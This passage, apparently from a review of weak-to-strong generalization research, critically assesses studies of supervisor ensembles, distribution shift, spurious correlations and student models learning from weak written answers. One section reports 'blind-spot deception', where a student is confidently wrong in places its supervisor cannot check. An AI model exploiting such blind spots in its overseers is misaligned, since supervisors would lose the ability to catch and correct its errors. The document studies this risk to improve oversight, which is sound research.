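It is also unclear why the students improved. On the random split of QuaRTz, the ensemble labeled the students' training questions less accurately than a single supervisor in eight of the 15 pairs, and the two never differed by more than 0.7 points. The Pythia-70M labels were about 50% accurate with or without boosting. The gains therefore do not seem to come from more accurate labels. The ensembles did predict individual answer tokens better, which may have given students cleaner text to learn from.

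Selection is another possible explanation for the gains. The researchers write that they used validation data to choose the number of models in each ensemble. But the number varies with the student even when the supervisor is the same, from two to five for Pythia-70M. If they used the students' scores to choose it, that would have inflated the gains.

### Bagging and boosting with GPT-2 on SciQ

Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, tested both bagging and boosting on SciQ with 2,000 test items. For bagging, they combined 17 copies of the smallest GPT-2 or seven of GPT-2-medium. For boosting, they trained three models one after another. The table shows accuracy with a single supervisor and then with the ensemble.

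| Method and supervisor | Supervisor | GPT-2-medium student | GPT-2-large student | GPT-2-XL student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging, GPT-2 | 0.661 → 0.689 | 0.659 → 0.678 | 0.676 → 0.688 | 0.682 → 0.682 |
| Bagging, GPT-2-medium | 0.694 → 0.714 | | 0.717 → 0.727 | 0.730 → 0.738 |
| AdaBoost, GPT-2 | 0.685 → 0.686 | 0.672 → 0.671 | 0.680 → 0.675 | 0.685 → 0.676 |
| Gradient boosting, GPT-2 | 0.685 → 0.695 | 0.672 → 0.672 | 0.680 → 0.688 | 0.685 → 0.679 |

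Bagging improved four of the five students, by 0.8 to 1.9 points, and boosting improved one of six. The standard error of each difference is about one point, assuming a correlation of 0.5, so none of the gains is convincing alone. Sang and colleagues do not report the spread across runs.

The baselines show roughly how large that spread is. A single GPT-2 scored 0.661 in the bagging experiment and 0.685 in the boosting experiment, although the setup was supposed to be the same. This 2.4-point difference is almost as large as bagging's entire benefit to the supervisor. Measured against the boosting baselines, two of the bagged GPT-2's students would have gained 0.6 and 0.8 points, and the third would have lost 0.3.

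Sang and colleagues attribute AdaBoost's failure to its later models, which focused on difficult examples, could not learn them, and no longer fit the rest of the data well. By the third round, accuracy had fallen to 0.52.

In another experiment, Qwen-1.8B labelled SciQ questions using background facts written by the larger Qwen-7B. Combining 11 rounds of labelling raised label accuracy from 0.749 to 0.768, but the Qwen-7B student improved only from 0.848 to 0.851.

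### Five supervisors from different families

*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* uses five different models as supervisors (GPT-2-large, OPT-1.3B, Pythia-1.4B, BLOOM-1B1 and TinyLlama) and Qwen-7B as the student. The simplest method trains the student on all five sets of labels and averages the losses. The Bayesian method treats the five labels as a small sample of those a wider range of supervisors might give, and trains the student to predict a distribution over possible label probabilities.

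In practice the two methods are closer than they sound. The student outputs a positive number a_k for each class, and the loss for a label of class k is

$$-\ln\frac{a_k}{\sum_j a_j}$$

plus a penalty on evidence for the other classes. The formula is ordinary cross-entropy for a student that gives class k the probability a_k/Σa_j, so only the penalty is new.

These are the average accuracies on SciQ over three seeds:

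| Source of labels | Without confidence loss | With confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| One supervisor, average of the five | 0.809 | 0.829 |
| One supervisor, the best of the five | 0.832 | 0.843 |
| Five supervisors, averaged losses | 0.832 | 0.853 |
| Five supervisors, Bayesian | 0.831 | 0.866 |

Without the confidence loss, neither ensemble beat the best single supervisor. An ensemble that only matches it is still useful, since someone without correct labels wouldn't know which supervisor is best. With the confidence loss, the Bayesian ensemble beat the best single supervisor by 2.3 points. This lead is about four standard errors if we count only variation between seeds, but about two if we count the uncertainty from sampling 1,000 test questions.

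With three supervisors on CosmosQA, the Bayesian student scored 0.760, compared with 0.731 for the best single supervisor. The other ensembles scored below both. On slot filling, where the model extracts details such as dates and names from a request, the Bayesian ensemble of five scored 0.721 and the best single supervisor 0.702. A third method, in which the supervisors jointly choose one answer, dropped from 0.703 to 0.671 when the group grew from three to five, mainly because TinyLlama was poor at judging the candidate answers.

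The confidence loss itself helped with all five single supervisors on SciQ and two of three on CosmosQA, but only one of five on slot filling.

### Where the studies disagree

Results conflict most sharply on AdaBoost with GPT-2 models on SciQ. In *EnsemW2S*, it clearly improved both supervisors and students, but Sang and colleagues found that it did nothing for supervisors and slightly hurt students. The training code and data sizes differed, and either could explain the conflict. The benefit of boosting in this setup remains unreplicated until somebody runs both versions side by side.

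Both of these studies indicate that a better GPT-2 supervisor may not help a much larger student. Sang and colleagues suggest that the gap in ability is too wide for the student to benefit. The kind of error may also matter, since voting mainly removes mistakes that only one or two supervisors make and leaves those that most of them share. Burns and colleagues found that strong students can already overcome errors that look random to them, so voting may correct many wrong labels that a strong student would have ignored.

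## When training and test data differ

Most of the replications so far use the same dataset to train the supervisor, train the student and test the result. This makes them easy in one respect, because the supervisor labels the kind of data it was trained on. The easy-hard splits in *EnsemW2S* are an exception, and Wen and colleagues also include out-of-distribution test splits.

People who supervise a more capable system may have to judge unfamiliar material. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who knows one type of scan and misreads images from a different machine. In their experiments, this kind of mismatch removed most of the gain on images and sometimes left students performing worse than their supervisors. On text, where the mismatch was milder, students still outperformed their supervisors.

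### Defining the shift

Jeon and colleagues call the supervisor's training data the source data and the student's the fine-tuning data. In the original experiment, both have the same distribution as the test data. Jeon and colleagues change only the source data, so the student and the ceiling still train on the kind of data that appears in the test. They measure the shift for a model f as

$$\Delta R(f) = R_{\text{tuning}}(f) - R_{\text{source}}(f)$$

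where R is the model's expected loss. If a supervisor's average loss is 0.6 on its source data and 1.5 on the fine-tuning data, the shift is 0.9. This measure cannot tell unfamiliar data from data that is simply harder, because both raise the loss.

### The 19 image corruptions

In the paper's best-known result, the student scored below its supervisor on 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption in ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs altered with effects such as noise, blur and frost. The supervisor, AlexNet, learned from clean photographs and then labelled corrupted ones. The student, DINO ResNet50, was an image model pretrained on unlabelled pictures.

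The 11 comes from averaging two analyses, which vary different things:

- **Random splits.** The supervisor is always the same ready-made AlexNet. The researchers divide the images between student training and testing in five random ways.
- **Reseeded supervisors.** The dataset stays fixed. The researchers give AlexNet a new final layer and train it with five different seeds, which produces five supervisors.

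The table shows some of the results. The supervisor accuracies are those of the ready-made AlexNet.

| Corruption | Supervisor accuracy | PGR, random splits | PGR, reseeded supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 0.74 | |
| Saturation | 45.7% | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| JPEG compression | 37.7% | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Zoom blur | 19.2% | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| Glass blur | 10.7% | −0.09 | −0.08 |
| Gaussian noise | 5.1% | −0.01 | −0.02 |

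PGR is negative on six corruptions with random splits and on 14 with reseeded supervisors. One of the 14 may be a misprint, because the paper lists a negative PGR for fog although the student's accuracy is slightly higher than the supervisor's. If the accuracies are right, the count is 13, and the average PGR across the two analyses is negative on 10 corruptions instead of 11.

Corruption shrinks the gain in both analyses, but the number of corruptions with a negative PGR differs. The same six have a negative PGR in both. For the others, whether the student beats its supervisor often depends on which version of AlexNet supervises it. The losses are also small, ranging from 0.2 to 1.7 points of accuracy with reseeded supervisors, so the typical student roughly matched its supervisor.

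It is less clear that unfamiliarity is the cause. Under Gaussian noise, about 95% of the supervisor's labels are wrong, and a supervisor that bad might be useless on familiar images too. The four corruptions on which AlexNet was most accurate also had the four highest PGRs with random splits. But accuracy isn't the whole explanation, because the supervisor was about equally accurate on defocus blur and glass blur, while PGR was 0.05 on one and −0.09 on the other. A control with an equally inaccurate supervisor on clean images would help separate the effects of unfamiliarity and inaccuracy.

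### How RAVEN weights its supervisors

Jeon and colleagues propose a remedy, RAVEN (Robust AdaptiVe wEightiNg), which uses several supervisors and learns how much to rely on each. AlexNet models that differ only in their random seeds can have similar accuracy on data like their training data but very different accuracy on other data, so it matters which one supervises the student.

1. Train several supervisors on the source data with different seeds. The main comparisons use three.
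2. Find the examples on which all the supervisors give the same answer. Train the student on these alone, giving every supervisor equal weight. This phase takes 10%, 20% or 50% of the training.
3. Switch to all the examples. For each small batch, combine the supervisors' predictions using the current weights, then adjust both the student and the weights to reduce the loss.
4. Replace any weight that has fallen to zero or below with a tiny positive number, rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and continue with the next batch.

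The loss is the cross-entropy between the student's prediction and the weighted sum of the supervisors' predictions. For a fixed student, this equals

$$L = \sum_i \theta_i C_i$$

where θᵢ is the weight of supervisor i and Cᵢ is the student's average cross-entropy against that supervisor's labels. Suppose three supervisors each have a weight of 1/3, and their values of C are 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3. A step of size 0.1 subtracts 0.09, 0.11 and 0.13 from the weights. After rescaling, they are about 0.36, 0.33 and 0.30. (The actual steps are much smaller.)

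RAVEN therefore moves weight toward the supervisor that the student already agrees with most. An untrained student may agree with a poor supervisor by chance, so RAVEN starts with the easy examples. The method also assumes that the supervisors' combined prediction resembles that of the best one. If two of three supervisors share a mistake, the weights could move toward those two.

In the image experiments, the most accurate supervisor usually received the highest weight. RAVEN students averaged 52.0% across three datasets, compared with 51.7% for students that learned only from the best supervisor. This is a good result for the method because identifying the best supervisor in practice would require correct labels.

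### Shifts in natural data

The other tests use shifts that occur in practice. The image tasks are iWildCam (animals photographed at new camera sites), Camelyon17 (tissue slides from a new hospital) and FMoW (satellite images from a different period). The text tasks are Amazon reviews by new reviewers and US medical exam questions (MedQA), for which the supervisor was trained on Indian exam questions (MedMCQA). The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over ten runs for images and three for text.

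| Task | Supervisor, student | Supervisor | Naive | Confidence loss | Bootstrapping | RAVEN | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | AlexNet, DINO ViT-B/8 | 43.83 | 46.82 | 47.97 | 48.76 | 52.79 | 94.76 |
| Camelyon17 | AlexNet, DINO ViT-B/8 | 66.90 | 67.83 | 68.90 | 70.84 | 73.67 | 97.93 |
| FMoW | AlexNet, DINO ViT-B/8 | 26.18 | 25.68 | 24.75 | 25.97 | 29.46 | 59.72 |
| Amazon | Llama 1B, Llama 8B | 68.17 | 68.60 | 68.19 | 68.59 | 71.14 | 72.15 |
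| Amazon | Qwen 0.5B, Qwen 7B | 66.34 | 67.69 | 67.12 | 67.79 | 70.15 | 70.78 |
| Amazon | Qwen 0.5B, Qwen 14B | 66.34 | 70.97 | 70.82 | 70.00 | 71.34 | 75.66 |
| MedQA | Qwen 0.5B, Meditron 7B | 25.70 | 26.00 | 26.30 | 25.80 | 26.50 | 27.60 |
| MedQA | Qwen 0.5B, Meditron 70B | 25.70 | 27.57 | 27.54 | 27.32 | 27.73 | 36.37 |
| ImageNet, no shift | AlexNet, DINO ViT-B/8 | 54.90 | 66.83 | 68.26 | 65.72 | 67.90 | 74.49 |
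| Amazon, no shift | Llama 1B, Llama 8B | 69.74 | 70.23 | 70.02 | 70.06 | 70.44 | 71.33 |
| Amazon, no shift | Qwen 0.5B, Qwen 7B | 67.71 | 68.61 | 68.18 | 68.32 | 68.94 | 69.42 |

On the three shifted image tasks, naive finetuning recovered almost none of the performance gap, with a PGR between −0.01 and 0.04, compared with 0.61 on ImageNet without a shift. None of the three differences between student and supervisor reaches two standard errors, even assuming their scores rose and fell together across the ten runs. In a variant of iWildCam where the supervisors learned from different camera sites, the naive student lost 5.4 points.

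On text, the naive student beat its supervisor in all five shifted settings, but the gain was smaller than without a shift. On Amazon reviews, PGR fell from 0.31 to 0.11 for the Llama pair and from 0.53 to 0.30 for Qwen 7B, even though the shifted runs had more student training data. The Amazon shift was also mild, since the supervisors scored only about 1.5 points lower on new reviewers, whereas AlexNet lost at least ten points on every ImageNet-C corruption. The MedQA results are weak evidence about students in general, because the supervisor scored 25.7%, about what guessing would give on four-option questions.

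Jeon and colleagues also trained a Qwen 7B chatbot to give harmless replies, using preferences from Qwen 0.5B supervisors that had learned to judge helpfulness. GPT-4o compared the replies with those from before the training. PGR, calculated from the win rates, was 0.22 with the shift and 0.23 without it. The shifted run had three times as much student training data, which may have hidden some of the shift's harm.

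RAVEN beat naive finetuning in every row of the table. Jeon and colleagues report a 55% improvement over the best alternative on images, but this is a relative increase, from a PGR of 0.10 to 0.16, and 84% of the performance gap was still not recovered. On ImageNet-C, RAVEN turned most of the negative PGRs positive, though usually to less than 0.06.

The text results are harder to explain. RAVEN gained about 2.5 points over naive finetuning with the Llama 8B and Qwen 7B students on shifted Amazon reviews, but at most 0.5 with the other three pairs. The supervisors' accuracies on these reviews varied by only a few hundredths of a point between runs, so choosing the best supervisor can hardly have produced a gain of 2.5 points. An equally weighted ensemble did slightly worse than a single supervisor in all five shifted text settings, so having more supervisors doesn't alone explain the gain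 either. Starting on easy examples may have caused it, but the paper tests RAVEN's individual parts only on the image tasks.

### The 2023 methods under a shift

The confidence loss beat naive finetuning in three of the eight shifted settings and one of the three without a shift. It did better on images than on text, where it helped only with Meditron 7B. On Amazon reviews with the Llama 8B and Qwen 7B students, it lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6 points, more than the variation between runs can explain. Jeon and colleagues tuned the training settings for every method, so this adds to the evidence that poor tuning isn't the only reason the loss does worse than expected. The drop in accuracy also fits Burns and colleagues' finding that the loss slightly hurts smaller students.

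Bootstrapping helped on all three shifted image tasks, by 0.3 to 3.0 points, but did worse than naive finetuning on ImageNet. On text, it beat naive finetuning in one of seven settings, by 0.1 points. The adaptive confidence loss did worse than naive finetuning in all seven text settings, as it had in most of Lang and colleagues' tests.

The Bayesian ensemble did worst. Its students scored below their supervisors in all seven text settings, by up to seven points on Amazon reviews. In its original paper, the method had beaten the best single supervisor. Jeon and colleagues wrote their own version and used supervisors from a single model family, so the failure could come from the implementation or from the lack of variety among supervisors.

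### Misleading backgrounds

Training and test data can also differ in their mix of examples. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied cues that usually go with the right answer but do not determine it. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. A model can do well on such data by using the background, but then fail on the minority of birds whose background doesn't match their type.

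The other datasets link age with gender in photographs of faces, cats with indoor scenes and dogs with outdoor ones, and nine kinds of object with their usual backgrounds. The minority makes up between 0 and 5% of the original training data. Liu and colleagues varied this share separately in the supervisor's data and in the student's, and tested all models on balanced data. They formed ten supervisor-student pairs from five image models, training only the final layer of each model.

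They also derived a formula for the gain in a simplified regression problem. If the student has plenty of data and the two models represent the background in unrelated ways, the reduction in error is proportional to

$$(d-1) + s\left[(m_{\text{test}}-m_{\text{sup}})^2-(m_{\text{stu}}-m_{\text{sup}})^2\right]$$

The three m's are the minority shares in the test, the supervisor's data and the student's data. The separation s is large if the supervisor represents the two groups very differently, and d is at least 2 and grows with the complexity of that representation. For a balanced test, the formula gives:

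| Minority in supervisor's data | Minority in student's data | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | (d − 1) + 0.20s |
| 5% | 50% | d − 1 |
| 50% | 50% | d − 1 |
| 50% | 5% | (d − 1) − 0.20s |

The student can be worse than its supervisor only in the last combination, when s is greater than about 4.9(d − 1). No amount of extra student data would then help. This is because the supervisor's errors are smallest on the mix of examples it was trained on, much as a fitted line is most accurate near the middle of its data, and the student inherits the supervisor's errors on the mix in its own data.

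In the image experiments too, the gain was usually smaller when the student's data differed in balance from the supervisor's. When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, a larger minority share in the student's data increased the gain in average accuracy in 36 of 40 combinations of dataset and model pair. When the supervisor had learned from the original biased data, balancing the student's data reduced the gain in 32 of 40. The second result is surprising because balancing is a standard remedy for this kind of bias, but it also gives the student more of the examples that a biased supervisor tends to mislabel. These counts show only whether the gain rose or fell, so they are evidence that a mismatch weakens the effect, but not that it usually eliminates it.

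Liu and colleagues address this by retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident, using a loss that penalizes confident disagreement with the weak label less. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. They also tested the 2023 confidence loss on Waterbirds and found that it helped less than their method. Differences between the figures in their tables imply that it still raised average accuracy by 1 to 2% in relative terms. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose by about 6% when the student's data was biased and by about 29% when the supervisor's data was biased. The 2023 loss may therefore be more useful against this kind of error than its average scores suggest, though the researchers tried four weights for it and the evidence comes from one dataset.

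### The limits of "almost everywhere"

Burns and colleagues' claim that students beat their supervisors in almost every setting should be limited to cases where the supervisor labels data similar to its training data. Under a large shift, image students often did no better than their supervisors and sometimes did worse. Language students still consistently beat their supervisors under a mild shift, but usually by a smaller margin. The original claim was mainly about language models, so the image results limit how far it extends more than they contradict it. None of these experiments tested language models under a shift as severe as the worst ImageNet-C corruptions.

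Gains on familiar test data may also fail to carry over when only the test data changes. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), supervisors and students learned from one set of human preferences and were then tested on another set in the same broad category. Students that came close to their ceiling on the original data were often fragile on the new data. The paper's remedy, ANCHOR, keeps the student's internal representations close to those of the pretrained model and gave the most balanced results across both kinds of test.

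But the gain sometimes persists when the test differs from the training data. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a stronger model learned only mathematics from a small expert. With the ordinary version of this training, its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, rose from 38.9 to 54.4. The expert scored 51.8. The stronger model's lead over the expert is only about five questions, but its improvement over its own starting score is much larger. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, its score fell from 26.3 to 25.9, a change too small to mean much.

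### Confident errors where the supervisor is unsure

A supervisor can also perform poorly on parts of a single dataset, and an average score may hide what the student does there. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, looked for cases where the student was confidently wrong and the supervisor was too unsure to correct it. They build on *Super(ficial)-alignment*, which found such errors in every setting tested, and more of them when the gap between models was wider.

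The supervisor was Llama 3B and the student Llama 8B. The data came from two sets of preferences about harmless replies, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. From each, the researchers took 5,000 examples for the supervisor, 5,000 for the student and 5,000 for testing. The four training pipelines combine two ways of training each model:

- The supervisor learns either by supervised finetuning (SFT), which means imitating the replies people preferred, or by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).
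- The student learns either by imitating the replies its supervisor preferred (also SFT), or by reinforcement learning with a reward model based on the supervisor's preferences (RLAIF, where the feedback comes from an AI).

For each test pair, a model's confidence is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how much more probability it assigns to the preferred reply than to the rejected one, averaged over tokens. A confidence below 0.5 is an error, since the model favors the rejected reply. A student's error is a blind-spot error if the student's confidence is below 0.25 and the supervisor's is between 0.25 and 0.75. The table shows blind-spot errors as a share of all the student's errors, along with the variance of the student's confidence.

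| Supervisor → student | PKU-SafeRLHF: share | PKU-SafeRLHF: variance | HH-RLHF: share | HH-RLHF: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT → SFT | 0.2% | 0.014 | 2.3% | 0.025 |
| SFT → RLAIF | 1.9% | 0.016 | 16.2% | 0.041 |
| RLHF → SFT | 0.6% | 0.014 | 4.0% | 0.025 |
| RLHF → RLAIF | 45.7% | 0.088 | 7.3% | 0.050 |

The variance of the student's confidence was the best predictor of blind-spot errors. Its rank correlation with them was 0.93 across the eight settings and 0.89 without the extreme value of 45.7%. An upper bound on the student's overall error had a correlation of 0.83. The covariance between the student's and supervisor's confidence had a correlation of 0.60, which is not statistically significant with eight settings. Osooli and colleagues used three seeds and one model family, and they describe the correlations as exploratory.

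The correlation is also partly built into the measures. The paper's table showing the spread of the student's confidence across test examples appears to list the pipelines in reverse order. If it does, those spreads closely match the reported variances. A student whose confidence is more spread out will have more scores below 0.25, so it will make more confident errors unless it is also more accurate. The variance is nearly another measure of the same thing, but it may still be a useful warning sign because it can be calculated without correct labels.

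The students were not more accurate. They favored the wrong reply in 47 to 56% of the test pairs, about the same as guessing. This makes the study a poor test of whether students beat their supervisors, though the students may still have written good replies, since a model can write well without assigning a higher probability to the better of two existing replies. The study's blind-spot errors come from models that barely distinguished the two replies by this measure, and the errors could look quite different in a student that had clearly learned the task.

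Osooli and colleagues call these errors "blind-spot deception" but caution that the measure does not prove strategic intent. Many confident errors also came from the supervisor. In 30% of the errors in the RLHF → RLAIF pipeline on HH-RLHF, the student was confidently wrong and the supervisor was not confidently right. Only 7.3% of the errors were blind-spot errors, so in most of that 30% the supervisor was confidently wrong too.

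## Written answers and students that are already trained assistants

Most of the replications use yes-or-no questions, and the student is usually a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. When a supervisor writes full answers, the student can pick up the supervisor's style, habits and false statements along with the task. A student that is already a trained assistant may answer well before the experiment begins, so it can beat its supervisor and still end up worse than it started. Naive finetuning often does badly under these conditions.

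### Pirate answers with wrong facts

In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI assistants, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, on answers from small open models. In the main task, four supervisors with up to 7 billion parameters answered 100 general questions in the voice of a pirate. The student trained on these answers and was then tested without being told to sound like a pirate, so it could only have learned the voice from its supervisor. GPT-4o rated each test answer from 1 to 10 for style, which the supervisor was meant to teach, and for content, which drew on what the student already knew.

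The supervisors' answers usually had the right voice but were often wrong. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon 7B answered like a pirate, greeting its "hearties", but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. The students learned the voice but became less accurate. When asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", GPT-3.5-Turbo listed several before it was trained on Falcon's answers. Afterward, it said in pirate talk that it would give some, then gave none. Naive finetuning lowered the students' content ratings well below their original levels, and worse supervisors lowered them more. It also often made GPT-3.5-Turbo worse at math word problems.

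In a side experiment, the students GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini trained on short biographies of 52 women, each in a different male-dominated job. Another GPT model had planted factual errors in the biographies. The training was meant to make the students write about women more often. Afterward, all of their test stories were about women, up from 71% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 92% for GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy rating fell from 8.97 to 7.80, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 8.76 to 6.81. The accuracy test asked about the same 52 women, so these drops partly measure how well the students had memorized the planted errors.

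Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student beats the same model without any weak training. Burns and colleagues compared the student with its supervisor instead. An assistant can beat its supervisor and still fail the standard set by Somerstep and colleagues. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 35.2 on two tests of chat ability before the weak training. After training on answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which scored 22.8, it averaged 23.4, slightly above its supervisor but almost 12 points below its original score.

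### Bootstrapping and a stand-in for the confidence loss

Somerstep and colleagues also tried the two main methods from 2023 on GPT-4o-mini. For bootstrapping, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned from each small model and then wrote the training answers for GPT-4o-mini.

They could not use the auxiliary confidence loss because OpenAI keeps the weights of its GPT models private, so outsiders cannot train them with a custom loss. As a substitute, they included every training question twice, once with the supervisor's answer and once with an answer from the strong model.

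In their own method, refinement, the student gets five of the supervisor's answers as examples in its prompt, writes new answers to the remaining questions, and then trains on those new answers. The table shows ratings averaged over the four supervisors.

| Method | TruthfulQA: content | TruthfulQA: style | AlpacaEval: content | AlpacaEval: style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
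| Stand-in for the confidence loss | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |
| Refinement | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |

Bootstrapping passed on the pirate voice but greatly reduced accuracy, while the stand-in for the confidence loss kept the accuracy and lost most of the voice. The stand-in's low style ratings are weak evidence against the real confidence loss, because half of the stand-in's training data was the strong model's own answers in its ordinary voice, which trained the student not to sound like a pirate. The real loss gives the student's predictions no weight at the start of training. When it does use them, they are the student's current predictions, which could include pirate talk by then.

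*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* used open models, so it could test a version of the confidence loss directly. The loss helped only a little. The Qwen student scored 25.3 with the loss and 23.4 with naive finetuning. Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 16.0 with the loss and 14.1 with naive finetuning, compared with 26.5 before training. Naive finetuning also lowered the students' scores on seven general benchmarks, and the confidence loss made the drop smaller in 13 of 14 comparisons. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the Qwen student fell from 71.8 to 67.6 with naive finetuning and to 68.1 with the confidence loss. The 14 comparisons involve only two models, so they are far from independent.

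The method may suit written answers poorly. Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, point out that the method was made for tasks with a fixed set of labels. For example, its threshold for balancing "yes" and "no" has no obvious equivalent in free text.

### The limits of refinement

Somerstep and colleagues explain the trade-off between voice and accuracy with a simplified regression model. In it, naive finetuning produces a weighted average:

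$$\text{student} = \gamma\cdot\text{supervisor} + (1-\gamma)\cdot\text{original student}$$

When γ is near 1, the student copies its supervisor's errors, and when γ is near 0, it keeps its ordinary voice. No value of γ makes the student talk like a pirate and also get the facts right. The bootstrapping ratings look like the result of a high γ, and the stand-in's ratings look like the result of a low one. This pattern applies to systematic errors. Random errors average out over enough examples, which fits Burns and colleagues' finding that students easily overcome randomly flipped labels.

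Refinement avoids the trade-off because the facts come from the student. When the examples were answers in a pirate's voice, GPT-3.5-Turbo correctly named Paul Newman in that voice. The student may still misidentify what the examples have in common, but under the study's assumptions, this error provably shrinks exponentially as the prompt includes more examples.

The follow-up, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025), uses a more general model and shows that refinement does not solve the problem, because the refined answers keep an error that more training questions cannot remove. For example, if five examples lead the student to write as a pirate 80% of the time and in its ordinary voice otherwise, a fifth of its new answers will have the wrong style, however many it writes. In a new pirate test with GPT-4o-mini, refinement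 preserved accuracy but did not fully transfer the voice.

The follow-up also tests an idealized alternative that groups the strong model's own answers by similarity, finds the group closest to the supervisor's answers and trains the student on that group. This transferred the pirate voice with no loss of accuracy, but it requires the strong model to already produce some pirate answers. Somerstep and colleagues warn that the procedure may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

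In another experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo was trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. It learned no math from naive finetuning, did better with refinement, and did best when trained on GPT-4o's answers. The gap between the last two results probably overstates how much of the student's existing ability refinement fails to bring out, because GPT-4o is more capable than the student and could have taught it something new.

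### When a student learns from its own answers

In refinement, the student writes its new answers before any weak training. In *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities* (Zhou, Shen and Cheng, 2025), the student relabeled the data after weak training, which made the next student worse.

They trained Qwen1.5 models on eight datasets at once, covering skills such as math, planning, logic and fact-checking. Each model learned from the next smaller one. Students that learned all eight skills together did about as well as students that learned them separately, and worse labels for one skill had little effect on the others. The trained student then relabelled the data, and a second copy of the strong model learned from the new labels. This copy was less accurate than a student that learned from the original supervisor. Mixing both sets of labels improved accuracy,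 but not to the level of that student. EleutherAI had found no consistent benefit from similar relabelling in classification.

Zhou and colleagues blame overconfidence and a lack of variety. The first student gave wrong answers to some questions its supervisor had answered correctly, and its labels passed those errors on. To address both problems, the researchers use a reward model to select supervisor labels that are probably correct but differ from the student's own. This raised PGR from about 0.3 to 0.5 with the smallest supervisor but made little difference with the 7B student.

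### Filtering out uncertain answers

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* suggests that a student's own answers can help if the researchers discard the uncertain ones. The supervisors were small chat models, and the students were much larger base models from the same families. The tests were GSM8K and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The method has two stages:

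1. The supervisor answers each question ten times. The researchers keep its most frequent answer if that answer's share of the ten reaches a threshold, and train the student on the questions that remain.
2. The trained student answers the discarded questions in the same way. The researchers add its confident answers to the data and train a fresh copy of the base model on everything.

The second stage is there because the first removes too many hard questions. As the threshold rose, the labels became more accurate, but the average difficulty of the questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on MATH's five-level scale. Counting and probability problems fell from 10.8% of the data to 4.3%.

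The table shows accuracy in percent with the best thresholds. The Deepseek supervisor and ceiling scores on GSM8K follow from the reported PGRs.

| Supervisor, student | Test | Supervisor | Naive | Stage 1 | Both stages | Ceiling | PGR, naive → both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, Llama 3 70B | GSM8K | 74.8 | 75.2 | 80.3 | 81.5 | 80.4 | 0.07 → 1.21 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, Llama 3 70B | MATH | 23.8 | 27.2 | 34.4 | 35.2 | 33.2 | 0.36 → 1.21 |
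| Deepseek 7B Chat, Deepseek 67B | GSM8K | 48.4 | 62.4 | 71.1 | 72.9 | 75.7 | 0.51 → 0.90 |
| Deepseek 7B Chat, Deepseek 67B | MATH | 11.4 | 16.8 | 21.2 | 21.8 | 19.6 | 0.66 → 1.27 |

The gains over naive finetuning are large. For Llama on GSM8K, the gain of 6.3 points is more than five standard errors, assuming the usual correlation of 0.5 between models. In four Llama settings on GSM8K, the second stage raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 points with filtering. Without filtering, it lowered accuracy in three settings and left it unchanged in the fourth. Most of these differences are close to one standard error, but they are consistent with the failure of unfiltered relabelling in the study by Zhou and colleagues.

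The method's results depend heavily on the threshold. With Deepseek on MATH, *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* reports a first-stage PGR of 1.20 at a threshold of 30% and 0.07 at 90%. Four of the seven thresholds did worse than naive finetuning. The researchers appear to have picked the best thresholds by test score, which again requires correct labels.

Yang and colleagues keep a supervisor's answer only if the untrained student, with a few of the supervisor's answers in its prompt, reaches the same final result. They then train the student on both models' solutions. On GSM8K, with Gemma 2B supervising Llama 2 70B, two rounds of this reached 56.0% accuracy, compared with 29.0% for naive finetuning. But the untrained student had already scored 56.5% with four of the supervisor's answers in its prompt, so these rounds mainly avoided the harm of naive finetuning.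 A further stage trained the student to prefer its own confident solutions over conflicting ones from the supervisor, which raised accuracy to 64.5%.

### PGR above 1

A PGR above 1 means that the student outscored its strong ceiling. This is possible because the ceiling is only the model's score after one training procedure on one set of correct answers, and a different procedure can produce a higher score.

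Noise could also produce a PGR slightly above 1. The three students above 1 in the table got between 10 and 15 more questions right than their ceilings, about one standard error in each case. Each was also the best result from many settings. On the larger, 5,000-question MATH test, the best Deepseek student's PGR fell from 1.27 to 1.07. It is safer to conclude that these students matched their ceilings than that they beat them.

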